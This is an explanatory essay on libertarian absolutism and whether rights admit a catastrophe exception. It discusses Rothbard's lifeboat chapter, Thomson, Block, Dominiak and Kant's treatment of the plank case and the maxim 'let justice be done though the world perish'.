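# Libertarian absolutism: rights with no exception for catastrophe

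## What does it mean to refuse a catastrophe exception?

Libertarianism is a family of political views that prize individual freedom and set tight limits on coercion. Libertarians accept force as a way to stop one person from violating another's rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism* explains that they reject it as a way to make people serve the overall good of society or even their own good. This position usually leads to familiar disputes over taxes, drug laws and licences. But it also raises the question of what to do if the only way to prevent an enormous disaster is to seize the property of an owner who refuses to give it up, or to hurt someone who has done nothing wrong.

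Many people who believe in rights accept a catastrophe exception, which lets anyone override a right when respecting it would lead to disaster. Libertarian absolutists reject this exception. They hold that a right against theft or assault is just as binding even when respecting it would lead to everyone's death. The American economist Murray Rothbard (1926–1995) gave the view its best-known form, and his followers and their libertarian critics have argued over it since.

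### Owning oneself and owning things

Most of these writers start from self-ownership, the claim that each person holds full property rights over his or her own body. A boxer may agree to be punched, but nobody may punch a passer-by who has not agreed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, self-owners control the use of their bodies, can transfer that control, and cannot lose it without consent. They can also claim compensation from anyone who uses their bodies without consent, and may restrain a person who is about to do so. Full self-ownership forbids a bystander from gently pushing one innocent person to the ground, even to save ten innocent lives.

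Unlike a person's body, land and objects start out without an owner, so libertarians add a rule for who first comes to own them. Under this rule, called homesteading, the first person to possess or use an unowned thing becomes its owner. For example, a settler who clears and plants an unclaimed field owns it. Rothbard's school applies the rule without egalitarian conditions. Left-libertarians also accept self-ownership but add such conditions, for instance requiring the settler to pay everyone else in proportion to the value of what he took.

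These two claims lead to the non-aggression principle, the rule that nobody may start force against another's person or property, though anyone may use force in response. A shopkeeper may throw a thief out of his own shop, but not a rival out of the shop next door. What counts as aggression depends mostly on who owns what. Walking across a stranger's empty field against his wishes is aggression although it harms nobody, while undercutting a competitor until he goes bankrupt is not, although it may harm him badly. Kris Borer (2010), in *Risking Aggression*, defines the principle entirely in terms of ownership, as the rule that people should use property in accordance with the owner's preferences. The economist Walter Block (2010), in *Rejoinder to Borer on the NAP*, disputes nearly everything else in Borer's paper but calls this definition correct.

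Both men apply the principle to governments exactly as they apply it to private persons, so they count taxation as theft. This makes catastrophe a practical problem for them, because taxes usually pay for armies, epidemic controls and flood walls.

### Limits, and limits on the limits

A person can treat a rule against aggression as a goal, and try to bring about as little aggression as he can, or as a side constraint, a limit on what he may do in pursuit of any goal. Robert Nozick popularized the term "side constraint" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Eric Mack, in *A Natural Rights Case for Libertarianism*, gives the example of an artist who may have every reason to pursue creativity but may not cut off other people's ears to make a wall decoration. Essential Scholars (2022), in an introduction to Nozick, compares the sentences "I can't be in two places at once" and "I can't murder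 Bob". The second expresses a moral constraint, since murdering Bob is physically possible.

Goals and constraints require different actions when breaking one right would protect several. Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *Some Ruminations on Rights*, a 1977 essay on Nozick's book, imagines a villain who will kill five people unless you kill Charles. The goal of minimizing rights violations would require you to kill Charles, but a side constraint forbids it, and Thomson reports that most people agree you should not kill him. Suppose, though, that violating John's rights would protect Mary's and Susan's. If their rights matter as much as his, why not violate his? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* suggests that the rights-based theorist treat the duty as personal to each agent, so I must not use John even if that would reduce how often other people use him.

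Deontology is the family of moral theories on which some acts are wrong because of the kind of act they are, even when they would do more good than harm. These theories can differ on how strong the constraints against such acts are. On threshold deontology, rights bind until the harm of respecting them passes some level, after which people may override them. Stelzig gives a typical case in *Deontology, Governmental Action, and the Distributive Exemption*, where the only way to stop a terrorist from launching nuclear missiles at China is to kill several innocent hostages. Stelzig thinks it undeniable that one may kill them, and concludes that rights have thresholds. Some philosophers doubt that a view with such a threshold still counts as deontology. Cook argues that it does, because the constraints keep their primacy.

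On the presumption view, libertarian rights hold unless strong reasons defeat them, and an ordinary emergency can be reason enough, even if it falls short of a catastrophe. Thomson, who is not a libertarian, gives an example in which snapping your toothpick in two would, by some quirk of nature, save a life, but you refuse out of contrariness. It seems that others may snap it anyway. The philosopher Michael Huemer, quoted in Econlib (2013), bases his libertarianism on common-sense morality and holds that sufficiently important needs of others may override a person's rights. In Econlib (2010), the economist Bryan Caplan urged Block to treat libertarianism as only a presumption too.

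Absolutism is the view that rights have no threshold beyond which consequences override them. Its stock example comes from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which an officer needs coins from a Coca-Cola machine to make a telephone call that might prevent nuclear war. If the machine's owner refuses, the absolutist holds that shooting it open to try to save the human race violates his rights just as much as shooting it open to get a cold drink.

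### Vanished, outweighed or still standing

People who agree that an act is permissible in an emergency can disagree about what happens to the right that would ordinarily forbid it. Thomson explores this with a case in which a child will die without a certain drug. The only supply within reach is yours, in a locked box on your back porch, and you are out of town and can't be reached. She assumes that the rescuers are permitted to break the box open.

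Thomson holds that you had a right against this break-in and that the child's need outweighed it. On another view, you only ever had a narrower right, that nobody take your drug *when no child needs it to live*, and the rescuers respected that right. Thomson rejects this view because the rescuers must at least offer to pay toward the box and the drug afterwards, and she asks why they should if they took nothing you had a right to. In her terms, to *infringe* a right is to do what it rules out, and to *violate* it is to do so wrongly, so the rescuers infringed your rights but violated none of them. How much it takes to outweigh a right depends on how stringent the right is. The child's need is enough to justify opening the box, but it would not be enough to justify killing you.

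One may instead hold that the right still applies and forbids the act, so the break-in is wrong, though perhaps we should excuse it. Thomson finds this hard to sustain. We excuse people who acted in a rage, in ignorance or frantic with worry, but these rescuers may have acted calmly after weighing everything. If they did wrong, it is unclear why nobody would blame them. An absolutist can reply that somebody *may* blame them, and the libertarian argument starts roughly from this reply.

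Thomson points out that the view that a right vanishes in an emergency and the view that it still forbids the act both come from the wish to make every right absolute. If going against a right is always wrong, then a permissible break-in proves that there was no right against it. So anyone can make a right absolute by writing enough exceptions into it. The philosopher Roderick Long makes a similar point in *The Bleeding-Heart Absolutist Strikes Back* (Cato Unbound, 2012). A right to hit anything could be called more absolute than a right to hit anything except people, or the two could be called equally absolute rights to do different things, so calling a right absolute settles very little. Rothbard's school is distinctive because it allows neither an emergency exception within a right nor any outside consideration that outweighs it.

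Not every libertarian who starts from rights is an absolutist. In a footnote, Nozick left open whether side constraints are absolute or may be violated to avoid "catastrophic moral horror", and said he hoped largely to avoid the question. Mack defends an exception for necessity or catastrophe. He writes that a person caught in a freak blizzard through no fault of her own may break into an unoccupied wilderness cabin, because a theory that gives people rights out of respect for their separate lives cannot plausibly oblige them to freeze to death.

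### Three positions under one name

The cabin is a useful test, because writers who all sound absolutist treat it differently.

The strictest position forbids the act whatever the consequences. Borer holds this position, arguing that once anyone accepts a single violation, there is no logical limit to the violence people can justify. The traveller must stay in the snow unless the owner would want her to enter. Critics find this monstrous, but Julian Sanchez thinks it is coherent for someone who believes that morality concerns what you do to each individual rather than what happens in the world. He grants that an absolute constraint may require letting millions die rather than inflicting pain on one person.

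Rothbard holds that violating someone's rights in an emergency may be morally right and still be a punishable offense. In the lifeboat chapter of *The Ethics of Liberty* (online as Mises Daily's *Lifeboat Situations*), he leaves it to personal morality whether a desperate man should seize another's place, and insists only that the man is a criminal aggressor if he does. The libertarian legal theorist Stephan Kinsella (2025) similarly writes that breaking into a cabin to feed your baby in a storm might be morally mandatory but is still a rights violation.

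This position differs from Thomson's in what the owner may do about the intrusion, though on both accounts the parent may have acted rightly and the owner has a claim afterwards. For Thomson, the parent has done no wrong and owes at most the cost of the damage. For Rothbard, the owner may repel the intruder by force and prosecute him later, and may forgive him but need not. On Rothbard's position, then, a parent can have a moral duty to break down a door that the owner has every right to defend. The theory makes the owner's rights against the intruder absolute, but it does not cover what the parent ought to do.

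The law professor Sasha Volokh argues that people may infringe rights to prevent worse rights violations, but not to prevent harm that violates no one's rights. He applied this rule, with some discomfort, to an asteroid in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Asteroid defense and libertarianism*. The rule is not strictly absolutist, because rights do give way, but it is similar in that a death toll by itself never justifies an infringement. A blizzard violates nobody's rights, so the rule helps the freezing traveller no more than Borer's view does. But it does allow taxes to pay for police and courts, which Rothbard's school condemns.

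A general version of the idea, which the libertarian publisher FEE calls a "consequentialism of rights", tells people to minimise the number of rights violations. FEE objects with an example from the television series *Breaking Bad*, in which two men murder an innocent third man because nothing else will stop someone from murdering them both. The rule would justify the murder because one murder is fewer than two. Volokh's post is about taxation and does not commit him to that conclusion. But anyone who allows some rights to be violated to protect others has to say when such violations stop being acceptable, and Volokh does not do so in his post.

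### "Though the heavens fall"

Both admirers and critics of the strict view quote the Latin maxim *fiat justitia ruat caelum*, "let justice be done though the heavens fall". Nobody has found it in a classical author, but a character in a comedy by Terence mentions people who ask "what if the sky were to fall?", so the image was probably proverbial in his day. Later tradition tied the maxim to Piso, a Roman governor who condemned a soldier for killing a missing comrade. When the comrade turned up alive, a centurion halted the execution, and Piso had all three men put to death. Seneca tells that story without the maxim, as a warning about anger.

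The sentiment appears in the 16th century as the motto of the Holy Roman Emperor Ferdinand I, "let justice be done, though the world perish", which Kant took up in 1795. The version in which the heavens fall appeared in English print in 1601, when the priest William Watson called it a general maxim of the law. David Hume rejected the maxim in an essay of 1748, arguing that justice must yield to the public interest in extraordinary cases of necessity, which is in effect a catastrophe exception. The maxim became famous through *Somerset v Stewart* (1772), the case of an enslaved man whom his owner meant to ship out of England. The judge, Lord Mansfield, wanted the parties to settle, but told them that if they insisted on a judgment, they would have one whatever the consequences. American opponents of slavery later adopted the maxim. Charles Sumner interpreted it in 1854 as a promise to every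 man of his natural rights, and Thoreau used it to argue that a whole people must do justice, whatever the sacrifice.

Libertarians of Rothbard's school count the radical abolitionists among their forebears, and the maxim suits them in the abolitionists' spirit. In a passage that the Future of Freedom Foundation reprints, Rothbard wrote that justice, "not the weak reed of mere utility", must drive the movement for liberty. But libertarians also use the maxim to accuse one another. Block charged Borer with wanting to save the non-aggression principle "even if, literally, the entire heavens fall", words that Borer had not used. A reader commenting at Econlib (2009) made much the same charge against Rothbard and grouped him with Kant. The charge fits Borer better than Rothbard, who never told anyone to stand by during a catastrophe. Block's "literally" also changes the maxim's meaning. In Mansfield's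 courtroom the falling heavens were a figure of speech for trouble that England could survive, whereas Block and Borer were arguing about the end of the human race.

People who fear that advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone want governments to restrict the companies building it before any such disaster begins. Their demand has revived the question of a catastrophe exception, because an absolutist has to say whether the size of the danger changes what force anyone may use.

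## How does Rothbard keep rights absolute in a lifeboat?

Rothbard devotes chapter 20 of *The Ethics of Liberty* to an objection he had often heard. A ship is sinking, its lifeboat has eight places, and more than eight people want them. Anyone who doesn't get a place will drown. The objector says that no theory of individual rights works in this case, and concludes that there are no inviolable rights.

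In the chapter, which Mises Daily reprints, Rothbard speaks only of self-ownership, which a passenger can have in full without having any claim to a seat. He doesn't describe the case as a clash between the passengers' rights to life, as many people would, because the phrase "right to life" suggests that one person's right could entitle him to someone else's body or property.

### Hard cases

Rothbard first replies that the lifeboat is an unfair test. He argues that a moral theory is meant for people living ordinary lives, and that lawyers have long said hard cases make bad law. Most people agree that a parent should save a drowning child. If two children are drowning and the parent can reach only one, nobody gives up that principle, so he sees no reason to give up rights because of a lifeboat. In a note he adds that free markets make people richer and so make such emergencies rarer, though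 he grants that this does not settle what justice requires.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the parent cannot save both children, whereas a passenger without a seat can respect everyone's rights by drowning. The objector complains that respecting them demands too much. The pseudonymous libertarian essayist LiquidZulu, in *An Elaboration on the Nature of Law as a Subset of Ethics*, agrees with Rothbard about who owns the seats but rejects this part of the defence, because LiquidZulu sees no principled way to sort normal cases from abnormal ones. On this view, the distinction is as arbitrary as calling a situation abnormal because somebody in it is wearing a red shirt.

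An absolutist has a further reason not to appeal to the rarity of lifeboat cases, because a right without exceptions must hold in rare cases too. If Rothbard exempted the lifeboat from his theory, he would be granting the exception he meant to deny. He would also have nothing to tell the people in the boat, or a society facing a once-in-a-century epidemic. He may have seen this himself, because he spends the rest of the chapter applying his theory to the boat.

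### Finding an owner

Rothbard thinks the lifeboat is a question of property, and that it looks like a war of all against all only when we ignore who owns it. If the owner or captain is alive, or set rules before the wreck, their rules determine who gets a seat. The owner may choose first come, first served, women and children first, or any other rule. Other people may think his choice immoral, but they may not overturn it by force. It seems to follow that he may even leave a seat empty.

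If the owner has died and left no rules, Rothbard treats the boat as abandoned and open to homesteading, so the first eight people to reach it own their seats until the emergency ends. Anyone who throws one of them out is an aggressor and perhaps a murderer. People may race for the seats but not fight for them, since holding back a rival swimmer is an assault.

Rothbard admits that this is harsh but thinks the alternatives are worse. If justice required putting women and children first, men would have a lesser right to their own lives. If it favoured superior minds, some people would live at the expense of others, and somebody would have to decide who was superior. He cites *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens* (1884), in which a British court refused to excuse shipwrecked men who had killed and eaten a boy. The judge, Lord Coleridge, asked who was to measure such a necessity, and pointed out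 that the man who benefits from the killing would be deciding whether it was needed. Rothbard also rejects drawing lots, which an American court had suggested in 1842, complaining that nobody had explained why blind chance was fair. A slow swimmer might raise the same objection to Rothbard's own rule, since it can favour whoever happens to be nearest the boat.

Rothbard takes a starker case from Eric Mack, whose blizzard cabin example appeared earlier. Two shipwrecked men struggle over a plank that can hold only one of them, a case Kant also discussed. Here too, Rothbard gives the plank to whoever reaches it first. Block (2022) agrees in *Rejoinder to Dominiak on bagels and donuts*, and adds that if both men touch it at the same moment, they can toss a coin or bet on the next seagull.

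### What Smith should do

Rothbard reports that Mack and other "contextualist" libertarians draw a different lesson from such cases, arguing that people have property rights because they need them to survive and flourish. On their view, it would be ridiculous for a man to give up his life for those rights. So a man who can survive only by taking the plank acts morally in taking it, and the other man's right to it temporarily ceases to exist.

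Rothbard attacks the last step by separating what Smith, the man without a place, should do from whose right he invades by doing it. Political ethics, as Rothbard defines it, covers only the second question, because it deals with the proper use of violence, the extent of rights and the meaning of crime. Whether Smith should die heroically is outside its scope, as is whether he should be kind to his neighbours. So even if Smith should throw somebody out of the boat, he is still a criminal if he does it, and the owner of the boat or the heirs of the person he drowned may choose between pardon and full punishment.

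In a note, Rothbard questions whether the plank case is a conflict between property and morality. He argues that Smith grabs the plank out of self-interest. Only a moral egoist, which Rothbard says Mack was, would hold that self-interest overrides everything else. This answer does not cover a case where Smith seizes a seat for his daughter.

The main argument succeeds as a reply to the contextualists. That someone should take a thing does not entail that nobody had a right to it, as Thomson's locked medicine box also shows. But the argument leaves unclear what one person's right implies about what others ought to do. In a work on pollution that LiquidZulu quotes, Rothbard wrote that "law is a subset of ethics" and consists of statements about what people ought to do. If so, the law that makes Smith a criminal also implies that he ought to stay out of the boat, so it cannot be true that he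 ought to climb in.

LiquidZulu accepts this and concludes that no crime is virtuous, not even dragging a suicidal man back from the edge of a cliff. On LiquidZulu's reading, Rothbard never believed otherwise. When he wrote that Smith would be a criminal "even if" he should take the seat, he was granting only for the sake of argument that Smith should take it. Rothbard would then agree with Borer that Smith ought to drown. The libertarian writer Konrad Graf, whom LiquidZulu quotes to oppose him, separates legal theory, which identifies what counts as violating a right, from ethics, which deals with whether one should violate it.

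Rothbard's two statements are compatible if the "oughts" of law concern only force, that is, whether Jones, the owner, may resist and whether a court may punish. "Smith should take the seat" and "Jones may stop him" can then both be true, because they are about different people. But on this reading, Jones's right puts Smith under no obligation. Only Jones's permission to enforce the right is absolute, which is less than most people would expect from the words "absolute right".

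### An owner who will not sell

That is still a broad permission, since it lets Jones use force against a man who is only trying to stay alive. Rothbard reasons that since Jones has the right to prosecute Smith afterwards, he also has the right to repel him on the spot, in person or through a hired agent.

The reasoning does not depend on there being eight seats. Suppose a lethal epidemic is spreading and one woman owns the only doses of a vaccine. She made them from her own materials, has promised them to nobody and had no part in starting the epidemic. She refuses every offer. A crowd gathers outside her laboratory and prepares to break in.

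Rothbard would begin with the fact that she owns the doses. Her refusal is not aggression, since she uses no force against anyone. The people who break in are invading her property, whatever their reasons, so she and her guards may resist them. Afterwards she may prosecute those who took the doses, or pardon them. Whether they ought to have gone in is a matter for their own consciences. The number of people who will die plays no part in Rothbard's method, so the answer is the same whether the epidemic threatens ten people or the whole of humanity.

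Some of Rothbard's successors permit slightly more than he does. Dominiak (2019) explains in *Must Right-Libertarians Embrace Easements by Necessity?* that one branch of libertarianism recognizes property only in physical things and so rejects patents. On that view, a rival laboratory may copy the vaccine without permission, though this helps only if someone can work out the recipe in time.

The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who was prominent among Nazi lawyers for a few years, used public emergencies to argue against absolute rights. He reasoned in 1928 that a community under invasion cannot defend itself if property and personal liberty are untouchable. According to the Mises Institute's *Carl Schmitt and Murray Rothbard*, Rothbard would reply as he does about the lifeboat, that a right still exists when people violate it to survive. Schmitt did not think that an emergency abolished rights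 either, but he wanted a state whose leader had the authority to decide that there was an emergency. Rothbard gave that authority to no one, so health officials who came to take the vaccine would have no more right to do so than burglars.

### Bubble gum

Elsewhere in *The Ethics of Liberty*, Rothbard sets a limit on force that would apply to the guards, though the lifeboat chapter does not mention it. He holds that a criminal loses his own rights only to the extent that he takes away someone else's. In his example, a shopkeeper shoots a boy for stealing a piece of bubble gum. Rothbard says the shooting shows "a grotesque lack of proportion" and makes the shopkeeper a far greater criminal than the boy.

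This limit would protect somebody who runs from the laboratory with one vial and threatens nobody. If the guards can stop him only by killing him, they must let him go, and the owner must seek restitution later. The limit protects him because a vial is a small thing to steal, and the lives it might save still count for nothing. It would not protect a man who throws a passenger out of a lifeboat, because he is attacking a person's life.

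Dominiak and Wysocki (2023), in *Libertarianism, Defense of Property, and Absolute Rights*, argue that the bubble gum passage contradicts what Rothbard means by an absolute right. He wrote that someone who may not defend a piece of property against invasion does not have a total right to it. Suppose, then, that shooting the boy is the only way to keep the gum:

1. The shopkeeper has an absolute right to the gum.
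2. So he has a right to defend it.
3. Nobody has a right to defend property by disproportionate force.
4. The only defence available is disproportionate.
5. So he has no right to defend the gum, which contradicts step 2.

They call this the Property Defense Dilemma. It is worse for Kinsella, who holds that people may enforce every right they have, absolute or not.

They solve this by giving up step 2, using a distinction from the legal philosopher Matthew Kramer. A *strongly* absolute right outranks every competing consideration. A *weakly* absolute right binds at all times, but another duty can outrank it, and anyone who then goes against the right still owes a remedy. The shopkeeper's right to his gum is weakly absolute because the duty not to kill the boy outranks it. He must let the boy run, but he keeps his claim to restitution.

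Rothbard gives step 2 less support than one might expect. In the lifeboat chapter, he infers the right to repel an invader from the right to prosecute him. But in a passage that Dominiak and Wysocki quote, he derives all rights of punishment from the victim's right of self-defence, so a reader who doubts either right can hardly rely on the other to establish it.

Walter Block keeps step 2 and drops step 3. His "gentleness principle" requires a defender to use the mildest means that will work, but sets no upper limit on how harsh those means may be. A defender must use a rubber bullet if it would stop the attacker as well as a lead one, but the shopkeeper may kill the thief if nothing else will save the gum. Dominiak and Wysocki object that Block treats punishment quite differently. His rule for punishment is "two teeth for a tooth", so the shopkeeper could take about two pieces of gum from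 a thief he had caught, although he could have shot the same thief on the way out.

Block (2026), in *Libertarianism, Property and Rights*, replies that the difference is justified because the requirement of proportion applies to punishment but not to defence. A woman may shoot a man who is about to rape her, even though the death penalty would be too harsh for a convicted rapist. You may shoot a man who runs at you with a hatchet, but if he trips and knocks himself unconscious before you shoot, no court should sentence him to death.

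These examples show that a defender may inflict more harm than a judge may impose as punishment, but not that defence has no limit. Dominiak and Wysocki deliberately leave open how to measure proportion, and a sensible measure could permit killing to prevent a rape while forbidding it to prevent the theft of bubble gum.

Block also first denies that Rothbard ever applied proportion to defence, then retracts this because he had forgotten the bubble gum passage. He now calls that passage "definitive" and regards it as a rare lapse from pure libertarianism. Block himself holds that the shopkeeper may kill the child if nothing else will protect the property. He admits that such conclusions sound awful, but argues that if thieves go unchecked, bakers will stop baking, and thousands or perhaps millions of people we do not see will die.

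This defence has trouble with the vaccine case, where people die if property rights are respected. If unseen millions help to justify shooting a boy, it is hard to see why the millions dying of the epidemic do nothing to justify a burglary. An absolutist can say that the number of deaths has no bearing on anyone's rights, but then he cannot appeal to the starving customers either.

Block's better argument concerns ownership itself. On a walk, the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein once "gave" his student Norman Malcolm every tree they passed, on condition that Malcolm did nothing to the trees and never stopped their previous owners from doing anything to them. Malcolm owned nothing, and Block thinks that a shopkeeper who may not protect his gum is in the same position. The cases are not quite alike, since the shopkeeper can sue the thief and Malcolm had no remedy at all. Block answers that the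 thief may vanish or have no money, but that only makes the shopkeeper's remedy unreliable.

### A path across someone else's land

Dominiak has also tried to build necessity into property rights from the start. His model is the easement by necessity, a right to cross another person's land when there is no other way to reach a place. He starts from Block's example of a piece of land shaped like a bagel. A settler, B, homesteads the ring and leaves the hole unowned. With no tunnels, bridges or helicopters, B can keep everybody else out of the hole, although he has never worked it. Block thinks this goes against the point of homesteading and concludes that B must let would-be settlers through.

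Kinsella named this rule the "Blockian Proviso" and rejected it. In a post for the Mises Institute, he warned that it could grow into a general "necessity-easement". Dominiak thinks that it should. Without an easement, he argues, B's absolute ownership of the ring produces a contradiction:

- An outsider, C, has no duty to stay out of the hole, because nobody owns it.
- C does have a duty to B to stay off the ring.
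- If doing one thing entails doing another, a duty to do the first brings with it a duty to do the second.
- Staying off the ring entails staying out of the hole, so C has a duty to B to stay out of the hole after all.

Libertarians of this school claim that the rights they defend never conflict, so Dominiak concludes that B's right must be limited enough to let C pass. The same reasoning applies to someone who already owns the hole, who would otherwise have both a right to enter his own land and a duty not to.

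An absolutist might reply that C's freedom to enter the hole means only that he wrongs nobody by being there. This is consistent with saying that he wrongs B by crossing the ring. Gamrot (2025), in *The Labor Theory Of Property Does Not Mandate Easements*, also rejects the case for easements, and Kinsella (2026) reports that Gamrot wrote the paper to defend his criticism of the proviso.

Block accepts easements only for reaching unowned land. In *Rejoinder to Dominiak on the necessity of easements*, Block (2021) argues that any wider right of passage would be a positive right, meaning a right to other people's help, and that no such rights exist. He adds that if people could trespass to save their lives, the same reasoning would justify state pensions and unemployment benefits. Dominiak had already answered that an easement requires no help from anyone, since the owner need only refrain from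 blocking the way. Block expects that careful buyers would take out "access insurance" before settling anywhere, and he would make no exception for those who did not.

Dominiak asked what would happen if C could escape a deadly fire only by crossing B's land, and predicted that Block would allow B to keep C out by force. Block called the prediction highly accurate. He added the case of a man who falls from his balcony and catches hold of a flagpole belonging to a neighbour below, and held that she is not a murderer if she shoots him for refusing to let go. A year later Block conceded that a trespasser trapped inside the bagel must be free to leave, because no civilized law would impose death for so minor a crime. The same reasoning seems to protect the man on the flagpole.

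Even if the argument from contradiction works, it is little help to people facing a catastrophe, because easements settle conflicts between rights and the crowd outside the laboratory has no right to the vaccine. In *Libertarian easements revisited*, Dominiak (2021) therefore goes further. He imagines a captain who can save his ship and crew in a storm only by throwing a customer's cargo overboard. He argues that the captain ought to do it and owes the customer compensation, but that nobody may stop or punish him, because nobody deserves blame for doing what he ought to do. Dominiak says the same of a father who steals bread for his starving child. The child has no right to the bread, so no rights conflict here, and Dominiak relies only on the child's death being a much greater evil than the theft.

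This reasoning would permit opening the laboratory door. But it amounts to a broad catastrophe exception, since a threat to one child's life is enough to trigger it. Dominiak still calls the baker's right absolute because the father must pay for the bread. In Thomson's terms, the father has infringed that right without violating it.

Block compares compensated trespass to eminent domain, the power by which governments take land and pay for it. He says that an owner may ask an infinite price, and that an absolute right means nobody may take the thing at all. He explains the captain's case by an implied contract, since people who ship goods by sea accept that the crew may throw the goods overboard in a storm. This explanation works for a cargo owner who said nothing about storms, but not for a vaccine owner who has refused. Block says the father would have bought the bread if he could afford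 compensation. But the crowd at the laboratory may well have the money, so Block's only remaining objection to them is that the owner may ask an infinite price.

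## Did Kant think rights hold even if the world perishes?

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), the German philosopher often named as the origin of absolute rights, held that some duties bind us whatever their results. He defended the maxim "let justice be done, though the world perish", denied that a drowning man has a right to kill to save himself, and wrote that one must not lie even to a murderer. But each of these texts covers less than its reputation suggests, and in one case Kant allowed a state to depart from strict justice in order to survive.

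### Only the rascals perish

Kant discusses *fiat iustitia, pereat mundus* ("let justice be done, though the world perish") in *On the Opposition Between Morality and Politics with Respect to Perpetual Peace*, an appendix to his 1795 essay on peace. He calls the maxim true, if somewhat boastful, but takes it to mean that justice should reign even if all the rascals in the world perish from it. He writes that the world will not end from having fewer evil people, and that evil tends to defeat its own purposes.

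Kant also warns that the maxim does not permit people to press their own rights with extreme rigour, which would conflict with ethical duty. He addresses it to people in power, who must not narrow or widen anyone's rights out of sympathy or dislike. So the vaccine owner in the earlier example could not use the maxim to excuse her refusal, but it would forbid an official to seize her doses out of pity.

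Kant argues partly that nobody can trace the whole chain of causes well enough to be certain how an action will turn out, but anyone can know what duty requires. This is a good reason to distrust a politician who breaks treaties for the sake of a distant peace. The argument is weaker when the disaster is close and almost certain, as it is for people on a sinking ship.

Kant lets consequences affect when a ruler carries out a duty. A ruler must intend to reform an unjust constitution, but he may wait, because even a poor legal order is better than the anarchy that hasty reform might bring. A despotic state may also postpone reform while its neighbours threaten to conquer it. Kant still rejects any compromise between right and expediency, and says rulers must respect people's rights whatever the sacrifice. But the sacrifice he mentions falls on the rulers, and he does not ask what they should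 do if it fell on everybody.

### The last murderer on the island

Kant's harshest statements are about punishment. In *The Science of Right* (1797), he says that a court may punish a man only because he has committed a crime, and never merely to benefit him or society. He scorns the saying that one man should die rather than a whole people perish, and adds that human life would lose its value if justice perished. He is criticizing people who would let a criminal off, or reduce his sentence, to gain some advantage. In his example, doctors propose sparing a condemned man if he survives a dangerous experiment. Kant thinks justice is no longer justice if it can be traded for a benefit, so a court should refuse the proposal with contempt, even though the results might help everyone.

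He also imagines the people of an island who agree to dissolve their society and scatter across the world. Before they leave, he says, they must execute the last murderer in their prison, or they will share his guilt. The example shows that Kant did not think punishment had to serve a future purpose. It does not show what he thought people should do when justice leads to catastrophe, because the execution does the islanders no harm.

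Kant does consider such a test soon afterwards. Suppose a murder has so many accomplices that a state would lose most of its subjects by executing them all. Although they all deserve to die, Kant says the state must not destroy itself and return its people to lawlessness, so the sovereign may treat this as "a case of necessity" and deport the murderers instead. He keeps the exception narrow. It is an act of grace in individual cases, which no public law may turn into a rule, and it spares the guilty without permitting harm to an innocent person. Still, he justifies it by the consequences of executing everyone who deserves it.

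Mertens (2017), in *Emergencies and Criminal Law in Kant´s Legal Philosophy*, counts this among four killings that Kant exempts from the death penalty, despite his statement that every murderer must die. The others are a mother's killing of her illegitimate child, a death in a duel, and the case of the shipwrecked man on a plank. These exemptions make Kant look less rigid than his reputation suggests, but not always kinder. He spares the mother partly because the child was born outside the law of marriage, which he likens to goods being smuggled in, so the law may ignore its death.

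### Wrong, but not punishable

Kant discusses the plank, which Rothbard gives to whoever reaches it first, under the "right of necessity". This is the supposed right to kill someone who has done me no harm when my own life is in danger. Kant distinguishes it from self-defence, in which I use force against an attacker. The man on the plank has attacked nobody, so a right to push him off would permit violence against someone who has used none. Kant calls such a right a contradiction, and says that no necessity can make a wrong act lawful. Messner (2024), in *Tracing the Permission to Act in Necessity in the Germanic Tradition*, reads this last claim as a direct objection to any legal entitlement to act in necessity.

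Kant then argues that no court can punish the killing, although it is still blameworthy. If a law threatened death to anyone who pushed another person off a plank, a man in the water who obeyed it would certainly drown. If he disobeyed, a court might eventually execute him, but he might also escape. The fear of an uncertain death cannot overcome the fear of a certain one, so the threat could not deter him. Kant accuses jurists of confusing this impunity with lawfulness.

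Rothbard holds that the same man acted wrongly and may be punished, whether or not a threat could have stopped him. Kant would agree with Rothbard that the man on the plank may fight back, because Kant permits people to resist a wrongful attacker.

Kant's conclusion seems inconsistent with his account of punishment, because if courts punish people because they deserve it, it should not matter that a threat would not have deterred them. Arthur Ripstein defends Kant in his 2005 paper *In Extremis*, which Marshall discusses in *Life or Death on a Plank*. On Ripstein's reading, criminal law guides people by giving them reasons, and because it cannot demand virtue, the reason it gives is a threat. To deter someone, the threat must be worse and more certain than the danger he already faces. This is a point about the logic of threats, not a prediction of how frightened sailors behave. Some sailors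 might dread a trial so much that they would rather drown, but the law does not hold trials to influence people who happen to fear them. Kant can therefore say both that a criminal must deserve his punishment and that the state may punish him only where its threat could have given him a reason to obey.

Ripstein applies the same reasoning to a hiker who breaks into a cabin to survive a sudden storm. The hiker wrongs the owner, but the state may not punish him. The break-in is a wrong because rights, on this account, do not depend on what anyone wishes or needs. If the hiker's need entitled him to the cabin, the owner could use his own property only as far as other people's needs allowed, and would become a means to their purposes. Ripstein also excuses a parent who breaks the law to save a child, by treating the parent's act as the child's own.

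Marshall doubts several of these steps. A sailor might reasonably think that execution is worse than drowning because it is shameful, and this would be a judgment rather than a feeling. The hiker may not need an excuse, because no human life could be wholly independent of other people's needs. Marshall also suggests that if the law can give the sailor no reason to act either way, we should conclude that it no longer applies, not that he is guilty but excused. Kant would resist this suggestion, since he thinks an act can violate a right even where no court can respond to it.

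The argument about threats has the odd result that the number of people saved makes no difference to whether someone is excused. A dying man who breaks into the vaccine laboratory for a dose has the same excuse as the sailor, since he fears prison less than the disease. A healthy doctor who steals a thousand doses for strangers has no such excuse, because prison could deter her. Kant's reasoning excuses people who save themselves, and Ripstein extends it to people who save their children.

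### What rights are about

This indifference to numbers follows from how Kant defines right. Right concerns only how one person's choices affect another's freedom to choose. Responding to someone's wishes or needs is a matter of kindness, not right. The purpose of a choice doesn't matter either, so whether a buyer profits from a trade has no bearing on whether the trade is rightful. An action is right if it can coexist with everyone's freedom under a law that applies to all. Force is rightful when it removes an obstacle to that freedom, as when a court compels a debtor to pay.

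On this definition, a death toll cannot change anyone's rights, because it is not among the things that determine them. Kant wants to settle with mathematical exactness what belongs to each person, and says that only ethics leaves room for exceptions. He also holds that nobody may treat a person merely as a means to someone else's purpose, which is why the doctors may not bargain with the condemned man.

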